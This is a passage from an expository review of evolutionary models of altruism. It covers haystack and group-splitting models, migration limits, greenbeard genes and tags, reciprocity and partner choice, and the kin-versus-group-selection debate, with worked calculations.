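Relatedness can also rise by chance the longer a group lasts. Taylor and Wilson (1988), in *A Mathematical Model for Altruism in Haystacks*, calculated relatedness in groups that descend from one mated female. When the group stays at 20 members and all females mate after leaving, relatedness is 0.50 after one generation, 0.66 after ten, 0.77 after twenty and 0.96 after eighty. Some copies of a gene disappear by chance in each generation, so members increasingly inherit the same copy. In groups that keep growing, chance has less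 effect, and relatedness stays at around 0.55.

These figures describe a gene with no effect on fitness. Taylor and Wilson point out that the figures would hold over eighty generations only if costs and benefits were extremely small. Otherwise defectors would take over the mixed groups in that time, as they do in Maynard Smith's model. Taylor and Wilson also restricted their analysis to help given just before dispersal. If every group fills up to the same maximum size, help given earlier changes which individuals disperse but not how many, and altruism could then spread only in a completely inbred group.

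### Groups that split and die out

In haystack models, all groups dissolve at once. Bergstrom describes a second family of models, from the 1970s, in which groups die out at different times and migrants resettle the empty places. Defectors reproduce faster within their groups, but groups with more defectors are more likely to die out. Cooperation survives more easily in these models if each group has few founders, few individuals migrate, and defectors greatly increase their group's risk of extinction.

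In 2006 Traulsen and Nowak published a model in which selection between groups follows from individual reproduction. Individuals play the game with the other members of their group, and their offspring join the same group. A group that reaches its maximum size n sometimes splits in two, and another group then disappears so that the number of groups, G, stays constant. Groups of cooperators grow faster and therefore split more often. If selection is weak, splits are rare and there are many groups, cooperation is favourable when

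b/c > 1 + n/G.

The condition compares two contests. A single cooperator's descendants must first take over their own group. At each of the n − 1 stages of this takeover, cooperators are behind defectors by c + b/(n − 1), which adds up to (n − 1)c + b. The group's descendants must then replace the other groups. At each of these G − 1 stages, a group of cooperators is ahead of a group of defectors by b − c. When selection is weak, these differences can simply be added, so cooperators have the advantage if

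(G − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b.

This simplifies to b/c > 1 + n/(G − 2), which is almost the same as the first condition when there are many groups. With a hundred groups, the benefit has to be only 1.1 times the cost if each group has up to ten members, and about twice the cost if each has up to a hundred.

When groups rarely split, one type has time to take over a group before it divides. Most groups are then uniform, so cooperators mainly help other cooperators. Migration disrupts this by bringing defectors into groups of cooperators. If each group sends out an average of z migrants during its lifetime, the condition becomes roughly b/c > 1 + z + n/G, so each additional migrant raises the required benefit by the cost of helping.

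Splitting can also create differences between groups. If a group of 100 is half cooperators and each member joins one of two daughter groups at random, the share of cooperators in each daughter group will typically differ from 50 per cent by about five percentage points. When a group of ten splits this way, the typical difference is about 16 points. Selection between groups can act on these differences, and later splits add to them. In Hamilton's model, by contrast, new differences arise only because everyone leaves and regroups.

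Real groups may split and die out too slowly for this to work quickly. Bergstrom cites a 1995 study by Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who used extinction rates of groups in New Guinea to estimate that group selection would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread a rare cultural practice. They considered norms that a group's members can enforce on each other, so selection within groups need not oppose them. Strong altruism faces an additional problem because it becomes less common within every mixed group.

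### Groups that compete with their neighbours

In these models, a group does well if its members cooperate with each other. But groups may also face a dilemma with one another. Ispolatov and colleagues simulated a thousand groups of about 100 individuals, arranged in a ring. Individuals differ in how much they cooperate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and play the game with everyone in their group. Each group also plays against its two neighbours, using its members' average level of cooperation as its strategy. At both levels, cooperating benefits others but lowers one's own payoff, so less cooperative individuals do better within groups, and less cooperative groups do better against the same neighbours.

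Games between groups determine which groups split and which disappear. When a successful group split and one half replaced a randomly chosen neighbour, cooperation died out, even in runs without selection within groups. Cooperative groups mostly replaced other cooperative groups, just as cooperative individuals do on a ring when births come first.

Cooperation could persist if success also determined which neighbouring group was replaced or split. In one version, the group that splits replaces the less successful of its two neighbours. In another, a group disappears and the more successful of its neighbours splits to fill the gap. In both versions, the group that splits or disappears first can be chosen at random, but the choice between its neighbours must depend on success. More randomness in how groups split also raised cooperation, but not enough to sustain it when the neighbour to be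 replaced was chosen at random.

The team found the same pattern on a square lattice of 2,500 groups. When the benefit was 4.5 times the cost, the average level of cooperation settled at 0.59. Doubling the strength of selection within groups reduced it to 0.51.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020) note in *The cancellation effect at the group level* that in all earlier models of group selection, every group competes equally with every other group. This assumption makes group selection look more effective than it would be if cooperative groups competed mainly with each other. Ispolatov and colleagues show that cooperation can still evolve when competition is local, but the result depends on which neighbouring group is displaced.

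### How much migration altruism can withstand

Migrants make groups more alike, which can weaken group selection. *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (2011) describes a widespread claim that altruism cannot survive if groups receive much more than one migrant per generation.

*Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow* (Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha, 2013) traces this belief to the linear public goods game, in which benefits are proportional to the number of cooperators. In the paper's model, each new group descends from one existing group, and more productive groups have more descendants. Within each group, individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness. A fraction m of all individuals then moves to random groups, and if everyone moves, the model is the same as Hamilton's.

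Two members of a group are as closely related here as two breeders in Taylor's island model. But groups compete across the whole population, so local competition does not cancel the benefit of helping relatives. Under weak selection, an others-only good spreads if Rb > c. In large groups with little migration, R is close to 1/(1 + 2nm), and the condition becomes

b/c > 1 + 2nm,

where nm is the number of migrants per group in each generation. With one migrant per group, the benefit has to be more than three times the cost, and with ten migrants it has to be more than 21 times the cost. For the linear game, the pessimistic view of migration is therefore about right.

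Schonmann and colleagues then repeat the game for T rounds. Defectors never help. Cooperators help in the first round, and continue only if a large enough share of the group helped in the round before. They do not need to recognise anyone or remember who did what. The threshold is c/b, the share of cooperators at which a round starts to benefit those who help. With this threshold, the strategy is strongly altruistic, because any cooperator would have more offspring if it defected. If the threshold were higher, one more cooperator might start a long run of rounds that benefit helpers, and helping could be in its own interest.

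The supplement to the 2013 paper gives the R that rare cooperators need in groups of 20 when b is five times c. The migration rates below follow from the formula for relatedness in Taylor's model.

| Rounds | R needed | Highest share that can migrate | Migrants per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 9% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 19% | 3.8 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 32% | 6.5 |
| 500 | 0.024 | 42% | 8.5 |

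The preprint *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) reports that, with 500 rounds, cooperators can spread from rarity even if two-fifths of the population changes groups every generation. In groups of 50 with a benefit of three times the cost, a single round requires an R of at least 1/3, which allows just under one migrant per group. With a thousand rounds, its formula for large groups gives an R of about 0.07, which corresponds to about six migrants.

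Cooperation withstands more migration in the repeated game because cooperators' relatives are unevenly spread among groups. Suppose R is 0.1, so that on average a tenth of a rare cooperator's groupmates are also cooperators. If each groupmate independently had a 10% chance of being a cooperator, fewer than one cooperator in 50,000 would live in a group of 50 where at least a third cooperate. But groupmates often descend from the same few ancestors, which concentrates cooperators in some groups. By the paper's formula, about one cooperator in forty lives in a group where at least a third cooperate.

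Those few cooperators profit from many rounds, while the others lose c once and then stop. In the linear game, cooperators in groups with little cooperation keep contributing. The high payoffs in other groups only balance their low payoffs, so the average R determines the outcome.

This result corrects Boyd and Richerson's well-known 1988 prediction that conditional cooperation could hardly spread in large groups when it started out rare. They reached that prediction by treating groupmates as independent. Boyd later wrote a companion paper on the mathematical problem with two of the authors.

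The effect depends on cooperators giving up quickly. If they stop only after ten failed attempts, a thousand repetitions count as only a hundred rounds. The authors suggest that activities such as group hunting and food sharing could be repeated hundreds or thousands of times in a lifetime, but they leave others to test whether animals behave this way. But migrants in the model move alone and at random, and there would be more assortment if relatives moved together or groups turned away defectors.

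### Group life cycles that the environment imposes

The environment alone can create groups that last and then mix. Jones and colleagues simulated microbes under such conditions, which they call an "ecological scaffold". Patches of nutrients divide the population into groups, and occasional disturbances mix them. The altruists take up nutrients 2 per cent more slowly than other cells but produce a good that lowers the death rate of the whole group, including themselves.

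When nutrients are plentiful, a single altruistic mutant has a 0.00004 probability of taking over a group of non-altruists, compared with 0.006 for a mutant with no disadvantage. When nutrients are very scarce, the altruist's probability rises to 0.044, not far below the 0.058 for a mutant with no disadvantage. A group of non-altruists then has only about 16 cells, so random events matter more than a 2 per cent difference in uptake.

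Altruism does not last in a single group. A group of altruists grows to about 100 cells, so it has more chances to produce a non-altruistic mutant. Even when nutrients are scarce, a group is about twice as likely to switch from altruism to non-altruism as the reverse. When nutrients are plentiful, it is about 2,400 times as likely.

Patches and occasional mixing change this outcome. One type quickly takes over each small group, so groups are usually uniform but differ from each other. Groups of altruists also hold more cells than other groups. Jones and colleagues found that altruism could spread through the whole population and persist, even though the cells regrouped at random. They attribute this to chance rather than selection. However, their good is a whole-group good, and they consider the altruism effectively weak when nutrients are scarce. The simulations therefore do not show that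 an others-only good would persist under the same conditions.

### Kin selection under another name?

Maynard Smith's haystack paper also introduced the term "kin selection" (Birch and Okasha 2015). In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalled that the term came out of an evening's conversation with three other biologists in Oxford. They wanted to distinguish Hamilton's idea, which they thought was right, from Wynne-Edwards's, which they thought was interesting but false. Yet each haystack in Maynard Smith's model starts with a single female, so its inhabitants are a family.

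The founding-pair example shows why group selection and kin selection are hard to separate. A biologist can analyze it as group selection, using the Price equation to split the change into parts between and within groups, or as kin selection, calculating R and using Rb − c.

| | Between groups | Within groups | Sum | (Rb − c)p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | +0.375 | −0.625 | −0.250 | −0.250 |
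| Second generation | +0.551 | −0.102 | +0.449 | +0.449 |

Dividing either total by average fitness gives the same changes in the cooperators' share, a fall of 7.1 percentage points and then a rise of 13.7. To explain the same 52 cooperators and 40 defectors, the first biologist would say that cooperation spread in the second generation because groups differed more, and the second biologist would say that it spread because cooperators had more cooperators as partners.

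Jones and colleagues describe the equivalence of kin selection and group selection as the current consensus. It holds only for the modern form of group selection, which counts both the advantage of cooperative groups and the losses that cooperators may suffer within them. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* criticizes microbiologists for often explaining cooperation by the first effect and forgetting the second.

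Researchers still dispute whether one description identifies the cause. In 2006 Kevin Foster, Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks published *Kin selection is the key to altruism*. Fletcher, Zwick, Doebeli and Wilson responded with *What's Wrong with Inclusive Fitness?*, and Foster and his colleagues replied that nothing was wrong with it. They argued that true altruism evolves only if help goes disproportionately to carriers of the gene for helping, and that successful models of group selection also meet this requirement.

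Fletcher and Doebeli also apply their argument about accounting methods to group selection. In their view, the theories of kin selection and group selection each grew out of work on particular ways cooperators come to receive more help. Kin selection drew attention to limited dispersal and the recognition of relatives, and group selection to competition between groups. They argue that biologists could fully understand the evolution of cooperation without either concept.

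Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner defended kin selection on more practical grounds in 2008. They argued that its methods were easier to apply to particular species, and that group selection had caused confusion and wasted effort. Their claim about usefulness is compatible with Fletcher and Doebeli's claim that the methods are equivalent. Laurent Lehmann and colleagues had made a similar case in 2007, when they used relatedness to reanalyse the kind of group selection that Traulsen and Nowak had modelled. They called kin and group selection "two concepts but one process".

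The argument for kin selection is strong but incomplete for groups that last. In the founding-pair example, siblings alone raise R to 1/3, even when the founding partners are unrelated. R rises further, to 0.71, only because cooperative groups grew faster. A family tree would not show this second source of assortment, but a measure of relatedness based on the gene itself would include it.

Some researchers think inclusive fitness cannot handle certain models. Fletcher's list of publications, *Research*, includes two papers with Burton Simon and Doebeli, from 2012 and 2013, on models in which groups as well as individuals are born and die. In the 2013 paper, they define group selection by the effects of events that happen to whole groups, such as splits and extinctions, and argue that it is not mathematically equivalent to kin selection. The change in any one generation can still be written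 in terms of costs, benefits and relatedness. But a group's chance of splitting may depend on its size and composition, so predicting later generations requires tracking the size and composition of every group, which the average R does not show.

Schonmann and colleagues object more narrowly to a widely used method of kin selection, which Peter Taylor and Steven Frank introduced in 1996. The method estimates costs and benefits from the effects of very small changes in behaviour, but in the repeated game a small change makes almost no difference until the group reaches the threshold. The method would therefore wrongly predict that rare cooperators in large groups need an R above c/b, even after a thousand rounds.

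This is a failure of the method, not of kin selection in general. Schonmann and colleagues derive their own condition for weak selection by tracing group members back to common ancestors and calculating how many members carry a rare cooperator's gene. Strong selection changes the make-up of groups too quickly for that calculation, so they instead track the numbers of groups with one cooperator, two cooperators and so on.

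## Recognition, conditional help and choice of partners

In the models so far, cooperators help whoever is in their group, so they receive more help than defectors only if cooperators already tend to live together. But individuals can also produce assortment without family ties or lasting groups, by helping only certain partners, or by leaving or no longer helping those who give nothing back.

Selective helpers do not help every partner, so counting the cooperators in a group is no longer enough. One has to count acts of help. If defectors never help, a helping strategy spreads when

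(help received by helpers − help received by defectors) × b > help given by helpers × c,

where each kind of help is an average number of acts. Dividing the difference in help received by the help given produces a ratio that must exceed c/b, as R did before. Call it the assortment of help. Fletcher and Zwick (2006), in *Unifying the Theories of Inclusive Fitness and Reciprocal Altruism*, point out that David Queller's version of Hamilton's rule already covers conditional behaviour and partners who are not genetically similar.

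### Greenbeard genes

Hamilton imagined a gene that lets its carriers recognise copies of it in others, and Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as an example of the marker they might recognise. According to *Selfish genetic elements*, such a gene must give its carriers a visible marker, make them recognise the marker in others, and make them help those who have it.

Suppose that everyone meets one random partner and half the population carries the gene. Carriers give and receive help in half of their meetings, while non-carriers neither give nor receive it. The assortment of help is therefore 1, the highest possible value, and the gene spreads whenever b exceeds c. This remains true when carriers are rare, because a carrier that meets no other carrier gives no help and so loses nothing.

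The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* has a pair of neighbouring genes that work in this way. When food runs out, the amoebae gather into a single body. About 80 per cent of the cells become spores, and the rest die forming a stalk that helps the spores disperse. The gene *tgrC1* produces the marker, a protein on the cell surface, and *tgrB1* produces the receptor that recognises it. Both genes vary greatly between strains, and only proteins from matching versions bind to each other.

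In *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024) mixed normal cells with equal numbers of mutants whose receptor was always active. The mutants gathered in the regions that form the stalk, and the normal cells produced about 24 per cent more spores than they did on their own. But the mutants' own spore count did not fall significantly, so the experiment is better evidence that the mutants helped the normal cells than that they lost spores by doing so.

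A greenbeard gene is vulnerable to mutants that keep the marker but stop helping. These "falsebeards" receive as much help as true greenbeards but give none, so the assortment of help between the two types is zero. The marker excludes defectors who lack it, but among its carriers, greenbeards and falsebeards are in the same position as cooperators and defectors in randomly formed groups.

Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues also made a mutant that kept the marker but had no receptor. In an equal mix with normal cells, it largely avoided the stalk. It produced more than seven times as many spores as it did alone, while its partners produced 24 per cent fewer. It had this advantage only when its partners had a matching marker.

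Yet this mutant would not have taken over. It never produced more than half the spores in an equal mix with normal cells. When it made up half of a mix with cells whose receptor was always active, it produced only 31 per cent of the spores (1.4 million to their 3.1 million). On its own, it turned fewer than 3 per cent of its cells into spores, because cells also need the receptor to develop. The team suggests that selection removes such mutants whenever they have to develop without normal partners. A mutation that stopped the help without harming development would be a greater threat.

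A greenbeard gene is harder to cheat if a single protein provides the marker, the recognition and the help. Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, argue that this is true of *gsf2*, which makes yeast cells clump together when their surroundings turn acidic. Producing the protein slows growth in normal conditions, but the clumps protect cells from acid. A mutation that disables the protein removes the marker along with the help. When the team mixed carriers and non-carriers in equal numbers, carriers made up more than 80 per cent of the cells in clumps after 36 hours. In another test, non-carriers started at about 1 per cent of the cells, stayed near that share in normal conditions and became rarer in acid.

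Some non-carriers still got into the clumps, and they reduced the carriers' numbers. *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* describes a similar problem in baker's yeast, where the adhesive protein Flo1 binds to a sugar on the surface of all cells, including those that do not produce the protein. It is also unclear how strongly altruistic *gsf2* is, because Wu and Han compared whole cultures, which does not show how much protection a cell gets from its own protein.

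### Inherited tags

If separate genes control the marker and the help, a change in the gene for helping is enough to produce a falsebeard, an individual that carries the marker but doesn't help. Biologists call such markers tags. *Evolutionary game dynamics in phenotype space* (2008) reports that earlier studies found that tags seldom sustain cooperation unless the population has some spatial structure.

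Tags can still support cooperation for a time. Suppose a cooperator's offspring acquires a new tag. Its descendants help only each other, and no defector has the tag yet. Eventually one of them mutates into a defector, whose descendants exploit the others and spread, but by then another cooperator's offspring may have acquired another new tag. Cooperation can persist if new tags arise often enough. *Evolution of joint cooperation under phenotypic variations* reports that in a spatial model by Vincent Jansen and Minus van Baalen, altruism did best when the link between tag and strategy was loose, but not too loose, because many tags then coexisted.

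Helping can also destroy the variety of tags it depends on. Individuals with a common tag meet more partners who will help them, so common tags become more common until everyone has the same one. This is Crozier's paradox, and it also threatens kin recognition based on genetic markers. Scott, Grafen and West (2022), in *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*, found that tag variety can persist if individuals can meet several potential partners before interacting with one, because those with rare tags then have time to find a match. A rare tag is also a better sign of relatedness, so its bearers are less likely to interact with a cheat.

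### Help that declines with distance

Kroumi (2026), in *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces*, calculates how fast tags should change. In this model, an individual's phenotype consists of one or more observable traits, each with a limited number of states arranged in a ring. Any two individuals can meet. A cooperator helps a partner at phenotypic distance d with probability e^(−αd), so a larger α makes help fall off faster with distance. At each step, one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Occasionally an offspring moves one step along a ring from its parent's phenotype, or draws a new strategy at random.

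Mutation keeps reintroducing both strategies, so neither disappears for good. Kroumi therefore asks when selection makes cooperators more than half of the population on average over a long time. If selection is weak and the population is large, the condition is

b/c > (h − h₃)/(h₂ − h₃).

Here h is the average probability that two random individuals are similar enough that one would help the other if it were a cooperator. The quantity h₂ is the same average, but with zero entered for pairs whose strategies differ. For h₃, zero is entered when the recipient's strategy differs from that of a random third individual. The difference h₂ − h₃ therefore measures how strongly phenotype is associated with strategy. If there is no association, the difference is zero and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

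For one trait with five states, Kroumi's formula gives the thresholds below when strategies mutate on average once in every N births, where N is the population size. With graded help (α = 1), cooperators always help identical partners, but help those one step away 37 per cent of the time and those two steps away 14 per cent.

| Marker mutations per N births | b/c needed with graded help | b/c needed if cooperators help only exact matches |
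|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26 | 16 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 16 | 7.3 |
| 200 | 120 | 52 |

When markers rarely change, almost everyone has the same one. Two individuals can match even if their last common ancestor lived long ago, and one of their lineages may have switched strategy since. At a moderate mutation rate, distant relatives usually have different markers, so individuals that match probably share a recent ancestor and the same strategy. When markers change very quickly, lineages pass through all five states repeatedly, so most matches are coincidences, and a cooperator that helps a matching partner is helping an almost random member of the population.

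The threshold's rise at high mutation rates depends on the number of states being limited. In *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition*, Kroumi (2026) uses the same rule for helping but allows an unlimited number of states. Lineages whose markers have diverged then rarely share a state again, so faster marker mutation lowers the threshold towards its minimum.

Having more marker types also helps. In *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (Chen, Chen and Fu, 2026), individuals interact only with those whose markers match exactly, and a mutating marker changes at random to any of r types. When strategy mutations are very rare and markers mutate at the most favourable rate, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 7.2 for two types, 2.1 for ten and 1.2 for a hundred. The threshold again rises without limit if markers change too slowly or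 too quickly.

In these models, individuals need to perceive only a marker and don't have to know their family tree. But a matching marker is useful mainly as a sign of recent shared ancestry. A defector that arises by mutation inherits its marker from its cooperative ancestors, so it doesn't need to copy one. This is why more frequent strategy mutation always raises Kroumi's threshold.

### Reciprocity as assortment

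Reciprocators respond to a partner's behaviour rather than its appearance. The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which helps in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Fletcher and Doebeli describe it as a way of matching cooperative genotypes with cooperative behaviour. In *Hamilton's Rule Applied to Reciprocal Altruism*, Fletcher and Zwick (2004) argue that reciprocity and inclusive fitness depend on the same assortment of helping behaviour.

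In one example of conditional help, players are paired at random for a repeated game. After each round there is a 90 per cent chance of another, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. Each act of help lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. Two tit-for-tat players help each other in every round, but a tit-for-tat player paired with a defector helps only in the first.

| Share playing tit-for-tat | Help received by tit-for-tat | Help received by defectors | Help given by tit-for-tat | Assortment of help |
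|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 0.50 | 5.50 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 0.90 | 9.10 | 0.89 |

The figures for help are average numbers of acts per game. Both types are equally likely to meet a tit-for-tat player, so R is zero in every row. But the same partner goes on helping one type and soon stops helping the other. If p is the share of tit-for-tat players and w is the chance of another round, the assortment of help is

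pw/(1 − w + pw).

It must exceed c/b, here 1/3, so tit-for-tat spreads once it makes up more than about 5.6 per cent of the population. Below that, most tit-for-tat players waste their first act of help on a defector and rarely meet anyone who returns it. With a little assortment by type, even the first few tit-for-tat players could spread. At these payoffs they would need R just above 0.05, whereas unconditional cooperators would need R above 1/3.

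A tit-for-tat player has to recognise its current partner and remember that partner's last move. A false marker doesn't help a defector in this game, because a player has to give help to keep receiving it. A defector could still profit by helping until the last round and then defecting, if it knew which round was last, or by changing partners before anyone could respond.

### Why large groups weaken reciprocity

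Withholding help in a pair affects only the partner who failed to help, but in a larger public goods game it affects every other member of the group, including those who cooperated.

If reciprocators in groups of n help in the first round and continue only as long as everyone else does, a single defector stops all cooperation after one round. With the same payoffs and the same chance of another round, reciprocators spread only if the chance that all n − 1 companions are reciprocators exceeds 1/18. For pairs, they must therefore make up more than 5.6 per cent of the population. The threshold rises to 38 per cent for groups of four, 73 per cent for groups of ten and 86 per cent for groups of twenty.

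If more tolerant reciprocators in groups of four keep cooperating despite one defector, that defector receives 3 in every round. Each member of a fully cooperative group gains only 2, so defectors can invade. Punishing only the defector would spare the others, but it might reduce the punisher's own payoff.

*Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* objects that pessimism about large groups comes from models in which players help fully or not at all. For example, suppose each reciprocator gives what the other members gave on average in the previous round. In a group of ten with one defector, contributions then fall by a ninth each round instead of stopping at once. Over the whole game, the defector receives the equivalent of five rounds of full help, worth 15. Each member of a group of ten reciprocators gains 20 on average, so a rare defector does worse. In a group of twenty,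 however, contributions fall so slowly that the defector receives slightly more than 20. Adjusting contributions gradually therefore makes reciprocity possible in somewhat larger groups, but group size still matters.

### Leaving a bad partner

A cooperator can also respond to a defector by leaving. Fletcher and Doebeli cite a 2008 model by John McNamara and colleagues, in which individuals end an interaction if their partner is not cooperative enough, and choosiness evolves together with cooperation.

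Leaving partners who don't help changes who is paired with whom, and so raises R. Suppose that half the population consists of cooperators who always help but leave any partner who doesn't. Every other pair has a 90 per cent chance of staying together after each round, and everyone without a partner immediately gets a new one at random. Once the mix of pairs is stable, 91 per cent of cooperators have a cooperative partner, compared with 9 per cent of defectors. R, the difference between these proportions, is therefore 0.82, even though new pairs form at random.

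Defectors can respond by leaving each other, because a new partner might be a cooperator. If they leave after every round, 24 per cent of them have a cooperative partner at any time, compared with 76 per cent of cooperators, and R falls to 0.52. That is still enough to favour cooperation when the benefit is three times the cost. But if only one individual in a hundred is a cooperator, R is 0.08, because cooperators seldom find each other.

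Leaving a partner that defects requires less memory than tit-for-tat, because a cooperator needs to notice only whether its current partner helped. But it must be able to find another partner quickly, and it may meet the same defector again without recognising it.

### Leaving a poor group

In larger groups, individuals can leave without knowing who defected, as long as they can tell how much help they receive. For example, if half of all groups of four have three cooperators and half have one, R is zero, as in earlier examples. If the lone cooperators then leave and form new groups of four, on average three-quarters of a cooperator's companions are cooperators, compared with a quarter of a defector's, so R rises to 0.5.

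If one defector follows each set of four into its new group, R drops to 0.375. If two follow, R is 0.30, which is too low when the benefit is three times the cost. Defectors gain by following, because they also do better among cooperators. Leaving poor groups therefore works only if cooperators move sooner than defectors, find each other more easily, or keep defectors out.

Kroumi (2025), in *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games*, assumes that cooperators have the first of these advantages. The population is divided into many separate groups. Offspring of both types migrate with the same small probability, but cooperators' offspring have an additional probability proportional to α(1 − y)^γ, where y is the share of cooperators in the group they were born in. Here α sets the strength of the response, and γ determines how many defectors are needed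 to trigger it. When γ is small, even a few defectors make cooperators' offspring much more likely to leave.

If ordinary migration is rare, the additional migration helps cooperators when γ is below 2 and harms them when it is above 2. If ordinary migration is very frequent, the population is effectively well mixed and the additional migration makes no difference.

Kroumi explains the benefit by cooperators escaping from defectors and clustering together. But the formula points to another cause, at least for an others-only good. Each birth takes place in a randomly chosen group, so cooperative groups do not produce more offspring than others. As a result, b cancels out, and with rare ordinary migration the condition becomes

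α(2 − γ)/(6γ(γ + 1)) > c/2.

Cooperators gain here because of where their offspring settle. Offspring that stay often replace another cooperator, while those that leave are more likely to replace a defector. The gain would be the same even if nobody benefited from the cooperators' help.

The result also depends on defectors not responding to their surroundings. If defectors' offspring left defector-rich groups by the same rule, the additional migration would harm cooperators. Cooperators' offspring need to detect only the make-up of their group, and nothing in the model explains why defectors' offspring could not do the same.

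### Is conditional help still altruism?

Strong altruism cannot spread in randomly formed groups that play once, but tit-for-tat can spread among randomly paired players because those who use it return each other's help. When half the population plays tit-for-tat in the example above, a tit-for-tat player gains an average of 9.5 per game and a defector 1.5. In a large population with random pairing, switching strategy does not change whom an individual meets, so a defector that switched to tit-for-tat would gain an average of 8 more per game.

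Each act of help is therefore strongly altruistic within its round, since the helper gives up 1 and gets no share of the 3. Over a lifetime, the strategy stops being strongly altruistic once the help it brings back makes up for what the helper gives up, which here is also the point where it starts to spread. The same is true of cooperators who leave bad partners, because they end up with better ones.

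Researchers disagree about the period over which to judge an act's effects on the individual performing it. Richerson et al. (2003) call an act cooperative if the individual would be better off without it "at least in the short run", a definition that includes tit-for-tat. Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner count effects over the individual's whole lifetime, so they classify reciprocity as mutually beneficial. Fletcher and Doebeli instead group tit-for-tat with help among neighbours, because both depend on assortment.

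Conditional strategies differ, however, in what happens to an individual that stops helping. A tit-for-tat player loses its partner's help, but a cooperator in the tag models keeps its marker and still receives help, so its lifetime reproduction rises. The same is true of a greenbeard mutant that stops helping but keeps the marker and develops normally. Help based on markers can therefore be strongly altruistic over a lifetime, even though it is conditional. Repeated games can also involve strong altruism if the help an individual gets back doesn't make up for the reproduction it loses by helping. This is the case for the threshold strategy of Schonmann and colleagues, but that strategy needed relatives in the same group to spread.

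## Models in which strong altruism is said to spread without assortment

Several models seem to contradict the rule that strong altruism needs positive assortment. In some, groups form at random but last for several generations, and assortment arises after they form, so these models are consistent with the rule. In others, groups dissolve after one generation or do not exist at all, and strong altruism still appears to spread.

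In a very large population with randomly formed groups, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners. The difference in their average number of offspring therefore equals the effect of contributing on an individual's own reproduction, averaged over the partners it might meet. If cooperators spread, contributing must on average increase the contributor's own reproduction, so it is not strong altruism. This argument can fail if cooperators and defectors differ in something besides contributing, or if the population is small enough for chance to outweigh the averages. The questions for each model are whether R stayed at zero and whether contributors had fewer offspring than they would have had by defecting.

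### Two parents from the same group

Fontanari and Santos changed Hamilton's model only by giving each offspring two parents, who must be different members of the same group. The offspring copies the strategy of either parent with equal probability. As in Hamilton's model, individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to become parents. If individuals can also mate with themselves, cooperators die out, just as they do in Hamilton's model. The different outcome therefore depends on the rule that no individual can be both parents of the same offspring, rather than on sexual reproduction alone.

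In a group of two, both members are parents of every offspring. A cooperator paired with a defector has the lower payoff, but half of the pair's 2 + b − c offspring copy its strategy. The cooperator therefore has 1 + (b − c)/2 offspring that copy it, compared with one if it had defected. Contributing adds (b − c)/2 to this number whatever the partner does, so cooperators spread from any starting frequency if b exceeds c.

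In larger groups, payoffs again affect who becomes a parent, but the mating rule limits the advantage of the members with the highest payoffs. Suppose a cooperator is grouped with three defectors, c is 0.1 and b is 4. The cooperator's payoff is 0.9 and each defector's is 2.33, so the cooperator has an 11.4 per cent chance of being the first parent. If a defector is chosen first, it cannot also be the second parent, and the cooperator's chance of being chosen second is 16.2 per cent. The group has 7.9 offspring, of which 1.016 on average copy the cooperator.

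The same calculation for other benefits gives:

| b/c, with n = 4 and c = 0.1 | Offspring of the whole group | Lone cooperator's offspring, one parent each | Lone cooperator's offspring, two parents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 29.4 | 6.8 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 7.9 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 0.90 | 1.06 |

Rare cooperators can invade a population of defectors only if b/c is above 29.4. If c is 0.2 or more, no benefit is large enough. For groups of any size above two, the conditions are

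c < 1/(2n − 3) and b/c > (n − 1)(2n − 3 − c) / (1 − (2n − 3)c).

In large groups, c must be below about 1/(2n) and b/c above about 2n². In groups of 20 with a cost of 0.01, for example, the benefit has to be more than 1,100 times the cost.

Cooperators need a lower b/c to resist defectors when they are already common than to invade when they are rare. With n = 4 and c = 0.1, a population of cooperators resists defectors once b/c exceeds about 12.3, because a defector surrounded by cooperators has to mate with them, and half of its offspring copy the other parent. Between 12.3 and 29.4, the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators. This region is widest when the cost is high. At c = 1, a cooperator alone among defectors has a payoff of zero and never becomes a parent, so cooperators can never invade when they are very rare. But if b/c is large, they take over from any starting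 share above roughly (4n − 6)/(b/c), which is about 10 per cent in groups of four with a benefit of 100 times the cost.

Fontanari and Santos also ran simulations with separate males and females and found that cooperators then need a smaller benefit. Individuals compete only with others of their own sex, which has the same effect as making the group smaller.

### Costly in payoff, repaid in offspring

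R is zero in this model because groups form at random. A very rare cooperator is almost always alone among defectors, while a defector in a group of defectors leaves one offspring on average. Rare cooperators therefore invade exactly when a lone cooperator leaves more than one, which means that an individual surrounded by defectors would have more offspring by contributing than by defecting.

The act still lowers the actor's payoff, since a lone cooperator gets 0.9 instead of 1, but payoff no longer equals number of offspring. The benefit raises the group's output, and the mating rule returns part of the increase to the contributor, much as a whole-group good returns a share to its producer. If strong altruism means a loss of reproduction, the altruism that invades in this model is not strong.

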